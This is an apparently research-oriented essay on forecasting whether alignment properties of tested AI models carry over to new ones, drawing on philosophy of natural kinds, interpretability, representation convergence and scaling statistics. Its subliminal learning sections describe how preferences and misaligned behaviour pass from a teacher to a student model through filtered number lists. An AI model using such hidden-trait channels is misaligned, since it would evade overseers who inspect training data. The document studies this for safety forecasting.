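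A property can also be easy to project because it is easy to satisfy. For example, a model "gives no usable help with harmful tasks" if it refuses or if it is unable to help. This property may hold for one weak model after another and then fail for a capable one, because the weak models were all unable to help.

Whether a property is projectible also depends on the class. *Natural and Projectible Predicates* (2008), a philosophy blog post, points out that projection can run from some members of a class to others, not only from past to future. If several members of a class are green, others may well be green, but if several belong to a woman called Rachael, that is little reason to think that she owns the rest. Rachael herself objected in the comments that her owning some members would be good evidence about the others if the class were grapes from the vine in her yard, or sweaters with her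 name on the tag. The blogger replied that he had been assuming a fairly natural grouping, such as emeralds. "Models that have had preference training" may or may not be a natural grouping in this sense.

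## What makes a group of things a kind that supports induction?

Philosophers call a class a *natural kind*, or simply a kind, when its members share properties for a common reason. Every piece of gold consists of atoms with 79 protons, which is why every pure piece has the same density and melting point. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, contrasts classes like water and tigers with the class of things discovered on a Tuesday. Those things have almost nothing in common except the day, so studying one hardly helps predict what another is like. The class of preference-trained models could be more like gold or more like the Tuesday discoveries, depending on what, if anything, makes those models alike.

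### Sampling and dependence

Some inductions do not need a kind. In "Induction, Samples, and Kinds" (2011), Godfrey-Smith argued that philosophers had failed to distinguish two forms of inference, one based on samples and the other on how properties depend on each other. In *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, their introduction to the book containing his chapter, Slater and Borghini explain that the naturalness of kinds plays a significant part only in inferences from dependence.

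An inference from a sample is strong if the sample is large, broad and random. Suppose an auditor lists all 10,000 models on a website, draws 400 by lottery and finds that 120 fail a test. At least 95 percent of the possible samples of 400 come within five percentage points of the true failure rate, so the auditor can be fairly confident that between 25 and 35 percent of the 10,000 would fail. This inference doesn't require the models to resemble each other or the property to be a natural one. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give the example of using a random sample to estimate how many members of a group were born in France.

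An inference from dependence can succeed with a single case. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, observes that a chemist who has found the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has found the boiling point of diethyl ether in general. If she repeats the experiment, she does so to check her measurement, not to see whether other samples differ. She doesn't need to choose the sample at random.

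The chemist can rely on one bottle because chemists already know that pure samples of a compound share a boiling point. To see how much this kind of knowledge contributes, suppose two researchers test one model made by a certain recipe. Both start by giving it a 50 percent chance of passing. Ann is 90 percent sure that models made by this recipe either all pass or all fail, while Ben is only 10 percent sure. Both assume that otherwise each model has an independent 50 percent chance of passing. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, Ann now gives the next model a 95 percent chance of passing, while Ben gives it 55 percent. Ben needs many more cases to become as confident as Ann, but after ten passes in a row he would reach 99 percent.

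Thorn and Schurz similarly conclude that a random sample can support projecting a very artificial property, but that natural properties can be projected more reliably from small samples.

Godfrey-Smith thinks separating the two forms of inference clears up several old confusions. For example, he treats grue as a sampling problem, because collecting a green emerald before the deadline guarantees that it counts as grue.

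### Why measured models are not a random sample of future ones

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce strictly defined random selection in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903). The method must be one that would, in the long run, select every object in the collection as often as any other, and every sequence of objects as often as any other. Peirce thought that induction from such a selection was far more certain than any other kind of induction, but possible only for a finite collection.

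Models that developers will build next year can't be in any such draw, because they don't exist yet. Even among existing models, researchers test the ones they can get. Canale's seven models, for example, all came from one developer. Many models also descend from the same few checkpoints, so 30 test results may amount to far fewer than 30 independent cases.

Thorn and Schurz also require *domain stability*, which means that the properties of things, other than being in the sample, must not depend on which things are sampled. This is a safe assumption about emeralds but not about AI models, because publishing a test can change later models. If developers train their next models to pass the test, the measured and unmeasured models will differ partly because of the measurement.

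Some philosophers think that induction needs less than this. Donald Williams and David Stove argued that most large samples of any population resemble it, so any large sample we happen to have probably does too. Critics replied that this works only if the sample was drawn at random. Campbell and Franklin, in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, reject that objection and call the Williams–Stove thesis "undoubtedly true". Even if they are right, the argument is little help here. It is plausible when we have no reason to think the sample unusual, but we know that the measured models lack a training stage that the target model will have had.

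Researchers could make more limited use of random sampling by drawing training recipes instead of models. Suppose they list ten choices that a developer makes in training, each with two options, which gives 1,024 possible recipes. They pick 50 at random, train a small model with each, and test the models. The failure rate among the 50 estimates the rate for all 1,024 to within about 14 percentage points, even if the recipes don't form a kind. But the estimate applies only to small models, and it doesn't cover training choices that the researchers didn't think to list.

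A projection to a new paradigm therefore has to rely mainly on dependence. Let *q* be the probability that whatever made the old models pass a test also operates in the new model. Let *s* be the chance of passing if it does operate and *r* the chance if it doesn't. The forecast for the new model is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

With *q* at 30 percent, *s* at 95 percent and *r* at 50 percent, the forecast is 63.5 percent. Testing many more old models might raise *s* to 99 percent, but the forecast would rise to only 64.7 percent. Learning enough about the cause to raise *q* to 80 percent would bring the forecast to 86 percent. The main accounts of kinds differ over what a researcher would have to know to estimate *q*.

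### Quine and similarity

W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" treats kind and similarity as two versions of one notion. Black ravens support a generalisation about ravens because ravens are similar to each other in a way that non-ravens, such as shoes and fire engines, are not.

It's hard to say what this similarity consists of. Counting the sets that two things both belong to doesn't measure it, because, as Quine (1969) points out, things go together into sets in every possible combination. For instance, ten computer programs form 1,024 possible sets, and any two of the programs are both in exactly 256 of them. By this measure, two sizes of Qwen2.5 are no more alike than Qwen2.5 and a chess program. Counting only the properties that similar things share would work better, but it requires already knowing which things are similar.

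Quine thought that people are born with a rough sense of similarity, which natural selection has made fairly reliable, and that each science gradually replaces it with its own standard. In chemistry, two molecules match if they contain atoms of the same elements connected in the same way. Chemists can state that standard without mentioning any general notion of similarity.

Alignment research has no such standard yet. Size, architecture and broad type of training are easy to compare, but models that are fairly similar in all three, such as Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, can still behave very differently. Researchers can also compare models' internals, but they would still have to show that any similarity they find is relevant to the property they want to project.

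Slater and Borghini raise a different problem for similarity. A factory can make perfect copies of a widget, but few people would say that this alone makes the widgets a natural kind, while tigers seem to be one even though no two are identical. The widgets still support induction very well. If one cracks under a load of 50 kilograms, the others probably will too, because the same machine made them. For someone making a forecast, this common origin matters more than whether the widgets are a natural kind.

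### Boyd and Khalidi on causes

Richard Boyd developed an account of kinds to cover biological species, whose members vary and share no single defining feature. He proposed that a species is a *homeostatic property cluster*, meaning that its characteristic properties occur together because some make others more likely, because underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both. The mechanisms can be imperfect, so Manx cats are still cats although they have no tails. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) also allows that social groups can be kinds of this sort. Millikan reports that Boyd accepts that people sometimes share properties because others classify them together. Similarly, an AI model trained on text containing many descriptions of how AI assistants behave may learn to behave that way.

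On Boyd's account, a researcher who finds that polite refusals, truthful answers and obedience to instructions occur together in chat models should look for the mechanism that causes this. If the same human raters rewarded all three during preference training, the properties have a common cause, and a finding about one is some evidence about the others. If a model were trained without those raters, that reason for expecting the properties to occur together would no longer apply.

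Matthew Slater thinks the properties only need to form a stable cluster, with no need for the mechanism. His example, which Valero retells, is three friends, Peg, Ralph and Quinn, who like going out together. Anyone who sees one of them at the shopping centre can expect the others to be there. This inference works well until something changes. If Quinn moves to another city, predicting whether the three will still meet requires knowing why they met before.

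Manolo Martínez changed the story so that the friends are in a tense love triangle. Peg's presence by itself reveals nothing about where the others are, but seeing Peg and Ralph together is good evidence that Quinn is elsewhere. Training methods could interact similarly. Tool use and long reinforcement learning might each be harmless alone but together cause a failure that separate studies of each would miss.

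Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, where one or a few properties cause many others. His account doesn't require a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties in balance. In *Natural Kinds*, he looks to scientific practice to identify such kinds. Valero explains that Khalidi also rates a kind by how many generalisations it supports and how few exceptions they have. For example, electrons have only a few characteristic properties, but every electron has them.

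Khalidi's discussion of fish shows how this applies to categories defined by habitat or use. People once used "fish" for aquatic animals in general, including whales and starfish. Zoologists now use it for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Khalidi holds that the older category is useless for induction. Valero thinks this goes too far, because we can infer that an aquatic animal needs water and can probably move through it efficiently. But we can't infer whether it has a backbone. "Chat model" may be a category like the older one, since it describes where a model works. We can expect a chat model to answer when someone writes to it, but the label is a poor guide to what the model would do in a week of unsupervised work.

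### Millikan and copying

Ruth Millikan distinguishes *eternal kinds*, such as chemical elements, from *historical kinds*. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. The members of a historical kind are alike because of how they are related. Usually, some process copied them from each other or from a common model, or they developed in the same continuing environment, or both.

Her best-known example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, an American car. Valiants were all built from the same plan, with similar machines and with materials from the same places. A mechanic who has worked on a few can therefore predict a lot about another, including where the distributor is and that the fenders tend to rust before the rest of the body. These predictions sometimes fail because copying is imperfect and owners treat their cars differently.

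This account fits AI models better than the accounts based on elements and molecules. All copies of one set of weights are more alike than any two Valiants. Models that start from the same checkpoint and differ in a short final stage of training are the next most alike, followed by models of different sizes in the same family, which share a design and most of their training data. Models from rival developers share much less, though they may have been trained on the same websites or on each other's outputs.

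Millikan also explains why belonging to the same functional category isn't enough to support induction. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with surprisingly similar motions, but they use different bones and muscles. Natural selection explains why they all swim well, but an injury that stops a penguin from swimming wouldn't necessarily stop an otter. Similarly, two models may pass a safety test for unrelated reasons, in which case learning how to break one is little evidence about how to break the other.

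For this reason, Millikan argues that there can't be one science of psychology that covers humans, Martians and intelligent robots. She makes an exception for robots with designs copied from humans. Language models fall partly under that exception because they learn from what people wrote. This may justify some projections from people to models, for example about which false beliefs are common. It doesn't justify treating a model as a person in general, since the text records what people said and not the bodies, needs or childhoods that led them to say it.

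### Norton and local facts

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule, about kinds or anything else, could separate good inductions from bad ones. On his *material theory of induction*, facts about the subject justify each inference. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but an argument of the same form fails for a few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C. Samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

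One objection is that we know these facts only through earlier inductions, which depended on other facts. Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support one another in many directions, so they don't depend on a single chain of earlier inductions. This answer is reasonable for chemistry, where the uniformity of the elements is connected with atomic theory, spectroscopy and two centuries of measurements.

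In alignment research, the local fact that would justify an induction is often what the researcher is trying to find out. To project a refusal rate to a model trained with long reinforcement learning, a researcher would want to know that such training leaves refusal behavior intact. Few established results bear on that question, so the researcher may have to support the fact with experiments on a handful of checkpoints. Norton's theory at least makes clear what to look for, and a researcher who states the fact gives critics something specific to test.

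### What might keep AI models alike

At least five things could make models resemble each other in an alignment property. The table uses the example of a developer who adds long reinforcement learning to an existing chat model.

| Possible source of likeness | Effect of adding long reinforcement learning | Other changes that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Adds a new objective at the end | Different reward or grading method |
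| Human-written data | Keeps the old text but adds the model's own attempts at tasks | More machine-written text in pretraining |
| Architecture | None | New attention mechanism, mixture of experts |
| Copying between models | Keeps the inherited weights as a starting point, then alters them | Starting again without other models' weights or outputs |
| Selection by developers and customers | Continues, but only for behaviour they can observe | New tests, uses or customers |

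The *training objective* is the most direct source and the one a new paradigm changes by definition. Next-word prediction can reward a model for repeating common misconceptions, whereas a program that checks math solutions doesn't. But the program doesn't correct misconceptions about history either, so the effect of the change outside mathematics is uncertain.

Human-written data is probably the influence shared by the widest range of current models, since rival developers all rely on enormous amounts of public text. It could plausibly give models similar knowledge, style and popular errors, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to behave alike after 300 rounds of tool use, which very little human text describes in full.

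Architecture alone can't determine a model's alignment properties. Emergent misalignment, for example, comes from further training that leaves the architecture unchanged. Architecture could still matter indirectly by affecting what a model learns from a given objective and data.

*Copying* passes on faults as well as good behaviour, just as every Valiant got its fenders from the same plan. A model that starts from an old checkpoint is physically connected to the models researchers have tested, which gives some reason to expect old behaviours to persist. How long they persist depends on how much later training changes the weights. Copying can also connect a model to a different group. Because DeepSeek-V4 learned to reproduce several specialist models, findings about those models may predict its behaviour better than findings about DeepSeek-V3 do.

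*Selection* operates when developers discard versions that fail their tests and customers abandon products that annoy them. It can continue even when the training recipe changes completely, because a company that wants its models to refuse certain requests will keep testing for refusals. But, as with the swimming animals, selection makes models alike only in the traits selected for, and it can't remove failures that nobody notices. For instance, selecting versions by their scores on OpenAI's older evaluations would not have prevented the novel failures of its model for long-running tasks.

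A researcher can use this list by asking which source produces the property. If a model's knowledge of common misconceptions comes mainly from its pretraining text, adding reinforcement learning should leave most of it in place. If the model refuses harmful requests mainly because of the last stage of its training, the researcher has much less reason to expect the refusals to persist after a new last stage.

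### Objections

A class may not be a kind just because we can project a property across its members. "Jade" refers to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Both are hard, inedible and suitable for making stone tools, as P. D. Magnus points out in a passage that Valero quotes, so some predictions about jade are reliable. Millikan replies to examples like this that each mineral has its properties for its own reasons, so no common nature explains why an inference from nephrite to jadeite succeeds. "Models that pass our safety tests" could be a similar class, with a good record but no common reason for it.

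Quayshawn Spencer has argued, conversely, that something can be a kind without supporting many projections. When he was writing, physicists had made only six atoms of element 117, and each lasted less than a second, so nobody could measure the element's density or boiling point. Valero responds that physicists have nevertheless predicted a melting point of between 350 and 550 °C and a boiling point of 610 °C, using a detailed theory of how an element's properties depend on its atomic structure. Similar knowledge about untried training recipes would help forecasters, but there is nothing comparable to the periodic table for them to consult.

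Valero concludes that a class is natural to the degree that it supports projections. Not everyone will accept this as a definition, but it suits forecasters, who don't need to settle whether "language model" is a natural kind.

A single overall degree of support for induction is too coarse, because a class can be a good basis for projecting one property and a bad basis for another. Peirce observed that colour often varies within an animal species, while the number of principal bones seldom does. Models with the same pretraining may likewise share most of their factual knowledge but differ widely in how often they flatter users. If so, evidence that the class is useful for forecasting knowledge is not evidence that it is useful for forecasting flattery.

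New evidence can also change the boundaries of a class. John Pollock's unpublished note *Inductive Kinds* describes Europeans who believed that all swans were white, then saw black ones in Australia and gave up the generalisation rather than exclude the birds from the class. Someone who knew only European horses might take a zebra for a striped horse, but later exclude it from the class because of DNA evidence. Similarly, when a new model fails in a way that no earlier chat model did, researchers can conclude either that chat models sometimes fail like this or that the new model belongs to a different class. The DNA evidence gave zoologists a reason to exclude zebras that didn't depend on saving a claim about stripes. Researchers who exclude a model only because it failed have no such independent reason. If they always do this, the claim "chat models are safe" can never turn out to be false,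 which makes it useless as a forecast.

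## Are models trained by different recipes alike inside?

Models may share a property because they work the same way inside. A researcher who could show this would have a reason, independent of the record of earlier projections, to expect a result from one model to hold in another. Language models are unusually easy to inspect, since anyone with the weights can read every parameter and record every intermediate calculation, but it is harder to say which similarities matter.

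### The same circuit in different models

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the internal parts that produce a model's behaviour. They look for *circuits*, groups of components that together perform some function, and usually find a circuit in one or two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) asks what would justify expecting the same circuit in other models. It points out that nobody has established what a representative sample of language models would be, and that most available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests.

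It is also unclear what "the same circuit" means. Trott lists five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the model.
- **Development:** they appear after a similar amount of training.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
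- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for similarity between circuits, but some circuits also match in other respects. The best-known example is the *induction head*, a type of *attention head*. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens affect the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Researchers have found induction heads at similar relative depths in models of various sizes, and the heads develop similarly during training. Recognizing repeated sequences helps a model predict the next token, so the shared training objective plausibly explains the similarity.

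Trott's own test used a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token. Trott took four sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a set of open research models trained on the same data. Each size had nine versions that differed in their random seed. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and recorded how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

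At every size, attention heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. One curve, which predicted a model's highest score for this kind of attention from the training step alone, accounted for 95 percent of the variance across all the models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent than their timing. In the smallest models they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and positions agreed even less between sizes.

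The high R² doesn't rule out differences between models at any one point in training, because much of the variance is between early and late points. Trott acknowledges that attention patterns alone don't establish what a head does, and that this was a deliberately easy case, with nearly identical models and a simple mechanism. Even so, a researcher who found the head responsible for some behaviour in one Pythia model would have to search for its counterpart in the next.

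### Do more capable models converge?

According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ and one handles images while another handles text. A *representation* here is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for an input. The idea builds on older findings that networks with different random starting weights often develop similar features. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces these findings back to 2015. If the hypothesis were true of the features that matter for alignment, the choice of training recipe would matter less as models improved.

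Researchers compare how two models arrange the same inputs. They can't compare the models' internal numbers one by one, because the fiftieth number in one has no particular connection with the fiftieth in the other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested whether models place similar inputs close together. Suppose two models each process 1,001 sentences, and a researcher finds the ten nearest neighbours of every sentence in each model. If the two lists for a sentence share four members on average, the overlap is 40 percent. Unrelated arrangements would give about 1 percent. This measure is *local* because it considers only neighbours. A *global* measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1.

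Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even when the networks are no more alike. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled how inputs were paired between two models and compared the true score with the shuffled scores. After this correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Different models still had the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

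*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), however, shows that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction treats layers. If researchers compare many pairs of layers, keep only the highest score and then correct that maximum, the correction may remove a real trend. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more serious problem for projecting behaviour. It found that, in models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to the computation that turns it into an answer. The models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Neither number means much by itself, because CKA is one of the measures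 that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by network size. But the comparison shows that two models can get a high score without having learned anything in common.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to Huh and colleagues' inference from converging representations to a single underlying reality. Forecasters don't need that inference, but they do need to infer shared behaviour from shared representations. Two models might represent a user's belief that the Earth is flat in exactly the same way, yet one might agree with the user while the other corrects the mistake. Convergence would therefore be better evidence for projecting what models notice or know than for projecting sycophancy.

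### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also be alike because they descend from the same earlier model, which would make them a historical kind in Millikan's sense. Cloud and colleagues found a surprising sign of such descent, which they reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

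1. A researcher instructs a *teacher* model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researcher trains a *student* model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal.

In many of these experiments, the student names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could also pass between models. At first, though, the effect seemed to require the teacher and student to share a base model.

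A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains why. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and suppose that the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change as the weights change. One step of training toward the teacher's output moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

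Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student tends to move toward the teacher even if the inputs are only lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap could then be positive or negative.

### How much has to be the same?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which aspects of being "the same model" matter. They mainly used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Some of these share an *initialisation* (the random weights at the start of pretraining), and others share the order of their training data.

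Each teacher learned to prefer one animal and then generated lists of numbers. Each student trained on 10,000 of these lists. The researchers measured the probability that a student would complete sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the" with the teacher's animal. They trained control students the same way, on numbers from the teacher's base model before it acquired the preference.

They repeated this with many teachers and training settings. A student counted as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same animal and pair of models did. This rarely happens by chance. When the researchers shuffled the student and control labels, the 95th percentile of the success rate was about 4 percent for same-model pairs and about 2 percent for pairs that differed in both initialisation and data order.

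| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

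Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require the two models to share an initialisation, but it was far stronger when they were the same model. The medians leave out students that failed to beat every control, so the typical gain over all students in the lower rows is probably even smaller.

These shares depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so the difference between 14 and 19 percent means little. In Pythia, transfer between different models was often strongest after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

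Pythia teacher-student pairs transferred more when they shared an initialisation, but not when they shared a data order. In OLMo, a second family of open models, a shared initialisation made no detectable difference when teacher and student had different pretraining data. In those pairs, 37 percent of students beat every control, whether or not they shared the teacher's initialisation.

Even repeating the recipe for Pythia-160M didn't reproduce the model. Tang and colleagues retrained it with the same initialisation, data order and training software version, but on eight GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. They also trained a copy with newer software, which turned out to lower the learning rate on a different schedule. That copy's capacity for subliminal learning improved much less during pretraining,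 although the two schedules differed by only about 6 percent in total learning rate.

### Other models and other traits

Larger models show a similar gap between students that share the teacher's base model and students that don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters and a preference for cats to write a million lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists from the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

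A skill can fail to transfer at all between models from different families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model with extra training in counting letters, and the students learned from its answers to general instructions. Students from the same Qwen model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. The Nemotron student reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting, so it was capable of learning the task.

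*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation in which a preference for cats corresponds to a shift in the model's internal activity, along a direction that is partly specific to that model. Adding this shift to a model helped it predict text written by a model with the preference, most reliably when the two were the same model. It also worked between two OLMo 3 models of the same size, one trained to follow instructions and the other for long reasoning. This suggests that some model-specific details can survive different kinds of later training, which is encouraging for projections between models that share their pretraining.

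Reinforcement learning can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a certain animal only scored them. When the judge and student shared a base model, the student's preference shifted slightly toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

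One of Tang and colleagues' distillation methods gave a very different result. In this method, the student writes ordinary text, the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token at each position, and the student learns to match those probabilities. In their comparison of initialisations, data orders and pretraining data, every student developed a stronger preference for the animal than its control, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In further tests that included larger models and other model families, the teacher from a different model had more effect than one built from the student's own base in 13 of 30 pairs.

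The reason may be that the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name, even when the name never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter model. Models that share a vocabulary can pass on a preference this way even if they have little else in common.

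Two models can therefore be very similar for one purpose and have little in common for another. How similar they are depends on which property researchers compare and how they test for it.

### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of a cheap training method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

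W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, Nief and colleagues found that the effect grew with rank and then shrank. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as during training, but in 12.9 percent when it had none. Before training, it named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers.

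Tang and colleagues found that the effect doesn't require LoRA. When they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, the preference passed on. It did not pass on with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, at any of the eight learning rates they tried. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Lawrence Feng in which training all the weights produced the effect, but only with far more than 10,000 examples. Calling the effect an "artefact" is too strong, but Nief and colleagues are right that it is fragile.

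Because of this fragility, a failure to transfer could reflect the training method rather than a difference between the models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's instruction from lists of numbers that had no subliminal effect on the student. When they changed how the student trained, for example by adjusting only the weights that represent its input tokens, models that had shown no effect began to show one.

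### Transfer as evidence of likeness

Transfer between two models often depends on which one is the teacher, so it differs from likeness, which is symmetrical. In the distillation experiments, Pythia-160M passed its preference on to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also tested pairs of checkpoints from the same training run, using lists of numbers, and found that some were good teachers and poor students, while others were the reverse. They could predict the amount of transfer quite accurately by multiplying a score for the teacher by a score for the student and correcting for how close the checkpoints were. Weak transfer may therefore mean that the student learns poorly this way, even if the two models are closely related.

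Most of the detailed evidence also comes from a model with 160 million parameters and concerns preferences for animals, with a few tests on trees and colours. It isn't clear that a tendency to deceive users would behave like these preferences.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments train the student on the teacher's output or judgements, while a forecaster usually wants to know whether a new model will develop a trait through its own training. Two models could become sycophantic because human raters rewarded flattery, even if neither could pass a preference for owls to the other. The experiments are most relevant to a projection when the target model learns from the source models, as DeepSeek-V4 did from its specialists.

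### Reconstructing descent

Developers don't always disclose which models theirs learned from, so researchers try to work out the relationships themselves. Trott hopes for a *phylogeny*, a family tree that would predict which pairs of models share which mechanisms. PhyloLM, an early method that Yax and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how closely models are related from the similarity of their outputs. Similar outputs can have other causes, though, such as training on the same websites.

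Weights can give more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues wanted to use three published versions of Pythia-160M that supposedly had different initialisations. Some rows in a model's weights correspond to no token, so the training data never affects them and they only shrink during training. In all three versions, these rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the original model's starting weights. So the three models had started from the original's initialisation, and the researchers had to train new ones. Outsiders can't run this check on models with private weights, which include most of the frontier models people want to forecast.

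## How can the same scaling data support opposite predictions?

Outsiders who can't inspect a model's weights usually have to work from its test scores or those of other models. If they have scores for models of several sizes, they can fit a scaling trend and extend it, but the forecast depends on which models they include. In an invented example with only six models, different selections produce both a rising and a falling forecast.

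### Two recipes, three forecasts

Suppose testers have measured, without error, how often six models fail an alignment test. Three of the models were trained with recipe A and three with recipe B.

| Parameters | Failure rate, recipe A | Failure rate, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | – |
| 10 billion | 35% | 10% |
| 100 billion | 40% | 15% |
| 1,000 billion | – | 20% |

Within each recipe, the failure rate rises by 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. But a line fitted to all six models falls. Let *x* be the number of tenfold steps above 1 billion parameters and *y* the failure rate. The average of *x* is 1.5 and the average of *y* is 25, so the slope of the best-fitting line is

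Σ(*x* − 1.5)(*y* − 25) / Σ(*x* − 1.5)² = −10 / 5.5 ≈ −1.8 points per tenfold increase.

This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds in every group can disappear or reverse in the combined data. Here, the models from recipe B are larger on average and fail less often. The combined line therefore reflects the change from recipe A to recipe B as well as the increase in size, and the 25-point gap between the recipes outweighs the effect of size.

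Recipe A's line gives a forecast of 50 percent for a model with 10 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model measured. Recipe B's line gives 25 percent, and the combined line gives about 20 percent.

If the new model uses recipe B and differs only in size, 25 percent is the best of the three forecasts, because recipe A's models add no useful information beyond recipe B's own line. The combined line mixes the effect of size with the effect of a better recipe. It could still be a fair guide to developers' next models if they keep improving their recipes as they make their models larger. But the six measurements include only one change of recipe, which is very little evidence that the next change will also be an improvement.

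### Forecasting a third recipe

A new recipe, C, has no line of its own. One way to use the other two is a *hierarchical model*, which treats each recipe as a draw from a wider population of recipes. In its simplest form,

failure rate = αⱼ + 5*x*, where αⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here αⱼ is the failure rate of recipe *j* at 1 billion parameters, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of these rates over all recipes. Recipe A's rate at 1 billion is 30 percent, and extending recipe B's line back to that size gives 5 percent. The standard deviation of the two rates is 17.7 percentage points. Their mean is 17.5 percent, so the central forecast for recipe C at 10,000 billion parameters is 17.5 + 20 = 37.5 percent.

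The uncertainty around that forecast is enormous. If *k* is the number of recipes, *s* their standard deviation and *t* a multiplier that allows for having estimated *s* from so few cases, the 95 percent predictive interval extends on either side of the forecast by

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*) = 12.7 × 17.7 × √1.5 ≈ 275 points.

That gives a range from −238 to 313 percent. Since failure rates must be between 0 and 100 percent, the data from the two recipes don't rule out any possible rate. Using log-odds would remove the impossible values, but the interval at 1 billion parameters would still run from less than one in a billion to nearly 100 percent.

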